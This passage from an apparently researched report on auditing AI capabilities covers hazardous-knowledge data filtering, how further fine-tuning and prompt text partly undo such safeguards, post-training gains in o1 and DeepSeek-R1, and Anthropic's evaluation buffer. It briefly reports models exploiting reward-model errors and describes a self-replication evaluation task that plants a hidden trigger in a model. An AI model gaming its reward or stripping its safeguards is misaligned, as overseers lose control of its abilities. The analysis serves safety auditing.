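Filtering is of particular interest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The more common safeguards are training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests and screening what users type. EleutherAI's post about the same research, *Deep Ignorance*, points out that these safeguards are fragile and only plausible when people use a model through the developer's own interface.

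O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. They tried to undo both safeguards by training the models further on papers about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

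This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens equal 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and training on them took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the text, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the cost would matter much less to a government than to an individual.

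### Anthropic's filter for weapons material

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described a similar experiment at Anthropic in the same month. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the knowledge that the test could detect:

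(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. Measured in the same unit, O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed 42% and 50% on multiple-choice questions, so the two experiments' results are closer than they appear from the raw scores. However, Anthropic's model had much less hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues do not report the model's size or the share of text they removed, and they did not test whether later training would restore the knowledge.

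Chen and colleagues' comparison of filters is more useful to an auditor. They tested six filters for hazardous text and scored most of them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they added it as a second step after the small model.

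Models trained on text from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filter. The small classifier alone worked better than the two-step filter. Chen and colleagues calculated the F1 scores on documents that a language model wrote, and they suspect that real training documents differ too much from those for the scores to apply.

### Filtering as a loss of effective compute

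*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) expresses the effect of a filter in units of compute. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Because these models were too small to have dangerous abilities, the researchers instead tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

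They also compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Only about 23% of the documents in their dataset contained no medical tokens, so removing every document that contained any would discard most of the dataset. In the documents that their document filter removed, about half of the tokens were not medical. The token filter replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder that the model is never trained to predict.

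The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a series of models on unfiltered text and plot their loss on medical text against training compute.
2. Train a model on filtered text with compute C₁ and measure its loss on the same medical text.
3. Read off the curve the compute C₂ at which an unfiltered model has that loss.
4. Divide C₁ by C₂ to get the slowdown.

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. C₂ is the filtered model's effective compute on medicine, with unfiltered training as the baseline. The 6ND formula puts the largest model's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives these values:

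| | Training compute | Efficiency on medicine | Effective compute on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Document filter | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/30 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Token removal | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/7,000 | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

Changes in content and changes in compute can now be measured on the same scale, provided the subject is specified. On tests outside medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline, with a slight loss in biology. The ratio is finite only because the unfiltered model is the baseline. As with the model trained without code, a model trained on filtered text might never match the unfiltered model, however much more filtered text it is given.

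Like the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the slowdown grows with scale because the two scaling laws have different slopes. Loss on medical text falls more slowly with compute when the training text is filtered, so each increase in compute widens the gap. Rathi and Radford found this pattern for both kinds of filtering.

The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. By the 6ND formula, Rathi and Radford's smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is more than the 6 × 10¹⁶ in the table, so the calculation seems to extend the baseline curve below that model. Loss also overstates the token filter's effect, because the filter directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models medical exams, and the filtered ones scored near chance. But their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for such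 exams to be informative, so a score near chance can't show whether the slowdown is closer to 30-fold or 7,000-fold.

Their results on later training agree with those of O'Brien and colleagues. Restoring the largest model's medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

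### Evo 2

Evo 2 learns to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict text. NVIDIA lists versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from all domains of life. The developers left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, they did this to reduce the risk of misuse. This exclusion should be easier to apply than a filter for web pages, because sequence databases normally record the organism each sequence came from.

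Independent tests found that excluding the data gave limited protection. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training restored some of the model's ability to predict the excluded kind of sequence. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that excluded knowledge could be restored with little effort and in some cases had never been fully removed. These tests measured predictions about sequences. Making a working virus would also require laboratory work, and Progress Educational Trust notes that checking designs in the laboratory remains slow and expensive even for the model's legitimate uses.

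The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may come from the training data. Genomes share many patterns, so Evo 2 may have learned a good deal about the excluded sequences from the rest of the dataset, whereas an isolated fact about a laboratory technique is harder to reconstruct from other text. The two sets of tests also measure different things, since a model can get better at predicting sequences without being able to answer questions about them. Resistance measured on a language model is not reliable evidence of resistance in a biological one.

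### What filtering cannot prevent, and the replies

Sharkey and colleagues worried mainly that a model could work out dangerous knowledge it had not been taught. It might do so from a few useful fragments that a filter missed. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model may also combine harmless facts into a harmful conclusion, which even a perfect filter would not prevent.

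The filtered language models scored near chance on some hazardous or medical questions, so at these sizes they had evidently not worked out much of the missing knowledge, though small models are poor at working things out. Rathi and Radford found that filters became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still treats as open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

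A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across most attacks. However, none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

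They reply that a person who can find the text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but much less so when the model can draw on dozens of technical papers and explain them to a beginner. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers has a better answer, because it can decide which databases the model may search and for whom. Rathi and Radford add that a model with no knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring software more text to examine.

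Much of this knowledge also has good uses. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and vaccine developers need many of the same papers that other people might misuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. The developer would not have to train the complete model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training and the developer could add the missing material later. However, somebody could still steal the complete model.

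Safety might also become the only reason for a developer with a very large compute budget to discard text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute, not filtering for general quality can work best.

Filtering is less promising for preventing behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents but can develop a bad tendency without such documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judges filtering to be more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

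### What an auditor would need to see

Developers publish very little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found several companies that mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none that gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, attributes this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. The same article quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model, but an auditor can't judge from that statement whether the filter works.

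The auditor would need the filter's definition of hazardous text, its term list or classifier, and its threshold for removal, because filters that remove very different amounts of text can all be truthfully described as filtering for biological hazards. The threshold alone makes a large difference. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier removed 4.96% of the documents in the final phase when the threshold was a probability of about 1%, but only 2.02% when it was 50%. For the web text in the first phase, the two-stage filter with the 50% threshold removed 0.94% of the documents, a ninth of what the term list removed by itself.

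Error rates matter just as much. On a test set that included real web pages, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The first phase contained about 410 million documents. If 1% of them were hazardous, a filter with that recall would still miss about 73,000, three times the number of papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore the knowledge. Most web pages are less informative than a scientific paper, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model evidently did not learn very much from the hazardous documents the filter missed, though a larger model might learn more.

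Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels and found that when the error rate is low, even a small increase makes filtering much less effective. The auditor should therefore ask for error rates measured on a sample of the actual training data. Anthropic's two-step filter would have passed an inspection based on synthetic documents.

Samples of the text should include documents that the filter kept. Chen and colleagues read some of the flagged documents and confirmed that these contained the material they wanted to remove, but reading flagged documents can't show what a filter missed. Random samples of the remaining documents can only partly fill this gap. If an auditor reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing hazardous, the true share could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 375,000 of the 375 million documents that the term list left in place.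 The auditor would do better to concentrate on documents just below the threshold, or on those where two classifiers disagree. The removed text needs secure handling, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

An auditor can't determine what a model has learned just by reading its training data, particularly if the model can combine harmless facts into dangerous knowledge. The auditor should also ask for test results from two models trained with the same compute, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models should be tested with relevant text in the prompt, and again after further training on the subject. This need not be very expensive. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* took place under a contract worth $476,000, a small sum for a developer of leading models. However, results from two small models may not hold for a much larger one.

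Finally, the auditor needs to know when the filter was in use and what happened to the model afterwards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. A developer can also undo a good filter's effect later by loosening the threshold, adding a new source of scientific text, or connecting the model to a search tool. The developer should notify the auditor of any such change, because a rule based on training compute would probably miss it.

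## o1 and DeepSeek-R1: capability gained after pretraining

A model can improve a great deal after pretraining. Developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, or on answers written by a stronger model, and let the finished model work longer on each question. These steps may raise the model's scores a lot while adding little training compute, which is a serious objection to judging capability by total training compute.

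Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind make this objection in a joint post. They say that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably meant a more capable model. Their main example of how this changed is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%.

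The scores were measured, but the compute figures are guesses, because OpenAI has not said how much compute o1's extra training took. It is also not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The estimate is that the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for further pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Denain's trend for GPQA Diamond, about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, supports the claim about further pretraining. At that rate, 10% more compute adds half a point, and a 29-point gain takes roughly 260 times the compute. The 260 figure is crude, because the trend mixes models from many developers. The comparison also combines two changes, because o1 had more training and also uses more compute on each question.

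### Checking the figures for R1-Zero

The post's other example is easier to check, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek made R1-Zero by further training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone. According to the post, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 training steps, which used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

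DeepSeek's own figures are 15.6% and 77.9%. The final score is probably higher because the run continued to 10,400 steps, and the score jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

The one-fifth share looks much too high. It matches an estimate that Epoch AI repeats in *How far can reasoning models scale*, which gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP and about 2 trillion generated tokens for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, the later and more polished model. R1-Zero can't have generated nearly that many. Each step used 512 answers, so even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be about 211 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so the reinforcement learning used at most about

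8 × 37 billion × 211 billion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so reinforcement learning added no more than about 2%. This estimate leaves out some operations that grow with the length of an answer, but reinforcement learning's share of the cost is similar. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, about 3% of the $6 million that Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-V3. The corrected share strengthens the objection.

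Some of the 62-point rise was possible without this kind of training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

R1-Zero's training repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts.
2. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek also gave a reward for using the required format.
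3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward r and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all use the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The model can learn from these advantages without being shown how to solve the problem. But if all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer right. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, compared with only 0.16%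 if it solves the problem once in 10,000.

R1-Zero's answers became longer during training. Words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often mark a check or a change of approach, became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had given the model no worked examples to imitate.

The gains were largest on tasks like those in training. In programming contests, R1-Zero reached the 80th percentile of human competitors, up from the 59th for DeepSeek-V3. On repairing faults in real software, it scored 43.2% to DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%, and on following precise instructions it scored only 46.6% to DeepSeek-V3's 86.1%. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. The choice of problems is part of training data content, so these results fit Apollo Research's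 claim that capabilities depend on both effective compute and training data content, even though they count against using total raw compute as the measure.

### New abilities or existing ones

DeepSeek's account suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of what R1-Zero needed. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In early experiments, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME for models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that the base model has to be large enough. But in its later results, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Suitable pretraining data may therefore partly compensate for a model's small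 size.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved within k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

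They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate in one attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero. Average success in one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. Within 256 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

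Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning.

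Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't create new reasoning abilities and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence against new abilities. Of the six algorithms they compared on the same test problems, three produced models that scored 69.2% or 69.7% at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

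*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks. It reports that after longer training on a wider range of tasks, the model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. A finite number of failures can't prove that the base model would never succeed, but there is little practical difference between never succeeding and needing millions of attempts. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title contradicts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty. This could plausibly help because a model learns nothing useful from a problem it always fails, and practice on easier problems may enable it to solve a harder one for the first time.

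### What this means for absolute capabilities

Apollo Research's definition of absolute capabilities allows for any affordances, including a program that checks answers and enough computing power for 256 attempts. With both, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. If Yue and colleagues are right, the training raised the model's contextual capabilities and left its absolute capabilities about the same or slightly lower. Sharkey and colleagues tie audits to increases in absolute capabilities. Read literally, their rule would then require little new testing of the model, even though its success rate in one attempt had nearly tripled. If Liu and colleagues are right, absolute capabilities also grew, and the rule would require an audit.

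It would be unwise to make an audit depend on this dispute, because many harmful tasks don't allow 256 attempts. No program can confirm that a set of weapon-making instructions works, so somebody would have to test each version in a laboratory, at great expense and with a risk of discovery. Reliability also matters more in longer tasks, because gains at each step compound, as in the earlier ten-step example.

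The work of Yue and colleagues gives auditors a useful test, which is to let a pretrained model attempt a checkable task hundreds of times to see what later training might make reliable. The result is a poor forecast of the trained model's single-attempt score. With all six training algorithms, that score remained more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. The test could also miss an ability that longer training creates.

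### What a count of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek used distillation to give several smaller open models some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. The smaller models trained on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek's own models wrote most of the examples, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers to the reasoning problems.

The table uses these figures to estimate the compute behind the 32-billion-parameter student. It assumes three passes through the examples, where DeepSeek reports two or three, and counts the compute for generating them as if the teacher had written every token that was kept. It uses the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in place of the teacher's.

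| Part of the process | Compute |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the examples | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Writing the examples | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning of the teacher | up to 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pretraining of the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Counting only the compute in the student's last training run would include just the first row. The teacher's pretraining used about 1,300 times as much compute. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the same 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled student scored 72.6%.

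Adding the teacher's compute to each student's wouldn't give a total that reflects the student's ability. DeepSeek trained models of different sizes on the same teacher-generated examples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% with 32 billion. With the teacher's full training included, the students' compute totals would be much closer together than their abilities. The gains are also uneven across benchmarks. In DeepSeek's comparison, the smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but trailed it on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%).

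Distillation can also hide how a reasoning model got its ability. According to Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%. Both models score well, but Microsoft had first trained its model on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had used data from DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who saw only the compute for reinforcement learning would conclude that reasoning ability takes almost no compute.

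Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can take considerable compute even when the purpose isn't distillation. The joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers estimates that producing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pretraining compute budget, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. Models can also write the tasks, tools and marking schemes for another model's reinforcement learning, as they did for the open model Kimi K2. A FLOP count reflects very little of what a model learns from such tasks.

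When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model to score it. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. Estimates of the main model's training compute may omit the compute used to train and run reward models, whose quality affects what the main model learns. DeepSeek found that models can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, so that the reward keeps rising while performance on programming problems falls. It therefore used the reward models' scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second round of reinforcement learning.

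### Computation and tools at the time of use

Some improvements need no training at all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used published results to express such improvements as compute-equivalent gains . These are some of their estimates:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per use |
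|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and time | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Having copies of the model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
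| Training it on instructions and human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of the estimates are lower bounds. Toolformer, the model with the calculator and search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as capable overall as one with 20 times the training compute, because most of these improvements help with particular kinds of task.

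Extra computation at inference helps much more when a model has been trained to use it. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 and solved 24.7%. Having GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1 but barely improved the score. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake in its earlier steps, which independent attempts can't do for one another.

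Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences of inference scaling for regulation depend on where developers use it. Inference scaling means using more computation to run a trained model. If developers use the extra computation mainly when customers run a model, a regulatory threshold on training compute loses much of its value, because the same model can be weak with little inference compute and strong with a lot. If they use it inside the company to produce better training data, the gains can end up in the next model's parameters. Distillation from a reasoning model is a simple example of this.

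### GPT-5 and later evidence

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model. Epoch AI reasoned that post-training offered better returns than more pretraining at the time, and that OpenAI could scale it up sooner on a smaller model. If the estimate is right, a rule that required an audit only when a model's training compute exceeded its predecessor's would not have covered GPT-5.

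Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, and there is good reason to think the gains that need the least compute come first. In the charts that OpenAI and DeepSeek published, scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the one before. OpenAI said that o3, announced months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that tenfold increases every few months would bring reasoning training up to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, after which growth would slow to roughly fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would then be a noticeable share of total compute, but a FLOP of pretraining and a FLOP of reinforcement learning would still have the same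 weight in that total.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs, including experiments at various scales. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which uses figures the companies disclosed when they listed on the stock market. It compares a year of each company's compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. Some of the other work presumably improved the final models without adding to their compute totals.

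Developers with little compute also have a strong incentive to improve their methods. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a single year than MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and explains that companies like these two can stay near the leaders by using compute more efficiently. A small compute budget is therefore weak evidence for an auditor that a model is harmless.

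### What a performance-based measure can absorb

Unlike raw compute, effective compute can reflect most of these gains once an auditor has tested the finished model. The rough factor of 260 for o1 on GPQA Diamond is one such estimate. The method works whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a teacher model or a better prompt.

The auditor has to fix the test conditions as well as the task. On the Omni-MATH problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's effective compute when the model had one attempt but lowered it with 256. Tools and reasoning length can also change the result.

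A more basic limit is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Forecasts from smaller models may not help. DeepSeek's early trials with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, and a developer who had seen only those trials would have had no reason to expect R1-Zero's results. But DeepSeek got promising results from a model with about 30 billion parameters before it trained R1-Zero, so a larger trial can give some warning.

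Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind still suggest using compute figures, which are available before training begins, to choose which models to scrutinize, and using tests to find out what those models can do. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets.

Even a thorough test can go out of date when someone finds a better prompt or adds new tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous. The buffer would need to cover improvements that people make between tests, and published gains are only a rough guide to its size.

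## Anthropic's fourfold rule for new evaluations

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, is the clearest case of a developer using effective compute as an audit trigger. Sharkey and colleagues had proposed that developers advance in small steps but did not say how large the steps should be. In the policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic committed to a safety buffer that set the step at a fourfold increase in effective compute (Anthropic, 2023).

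The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level requires stronger security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, so it needed a way to tell when a model was getting close.

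In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

### The arithmetic of the buffer

Version 1.0 required tests for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two points.

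Suppose the warning tests would first detect something at an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, so that the real danger begins at 6 × 10²⁶. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below 10²⁶ FLOP and it passes. The next test comes at just under 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, where the model fails, and the remaining margin is

6 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10²⁶) = 1.5

In the best case, the test falls exactly at the warning level and the full sixfold buffer remains. In general, the smallest margin is the buffer divided by the interval. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might call for a test after every doubling, which would raise the smallest margin from 1.5 to 3.

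The margin matters because Anthropic intended training to continue during the evaluations. A run on a fixed number of processors adds compute at a steady rate, so if it reaches the fourfold mark in 60 days, it will have used 50% more compute 30 days later. In the worst case, that uses up the whole margin. Anthropic warned that meaningful evaluations can be very time-consuming because they often involve fine-tuning the model first. Later versions of the policy aimed to finish testing within about a month, which would just fit within the margin in this example but not in a shorter run.

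### Whether the warning came early enough

A sixfold buffer in effective compute is useful only if the tests give warning that far ahead. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five provisional tasks, such as fine-tuning an open model to insult anyone who asks for its birthday but otherwise behave normally. The tasks were meant to take a human expert two to eight hours, and the model was allowed about $1,000 of computation per attempt. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning level was passing half of the tasks. Anthropic chose these low thresholds to create the buffer, but it gave no measurement showing that they provided a sixfold one.

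The earlier example of a ten-step task roughly illustrates what could happen within the buffer. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would succeed in about 22% after a fourfold increase and 26% after a sixfold one. Such gradual growth leaves time to react. But an ability that appears suddenly could go from absent to reliable within the same sixfold range, in which case the buffer would provide no protection.

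Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged the problem on its page of policy updates, which lists the ways it fell short of version 1.0 during the first year. It had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because current techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. Such omissions make a model seem further from dangerous capabilities than it is, which uses up part of the buffer unnoticed.

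Version 1.0 counted a model as level 3 if it could reach the dangerous capability with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This allowance would cover several of the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues listed. It might not have covered the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which cost about 3% of what Epoch AI estimates its base model cost to train.

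Version 2.0 (October 2024) dropped both the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer. In the change log, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to specify a precise buffer. Anthropic instead required its testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to estimate informally how much a model would improve before the next round of tests.

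### From an input to a measured output

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that would have been needed to train a model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. It proposed to track this through the model's capabilities, which are an output of training, for example by measuring loss on a test set. Anthropic never defined the fourfold rule in terms of total FLOP multiplied by an efficiency figure.

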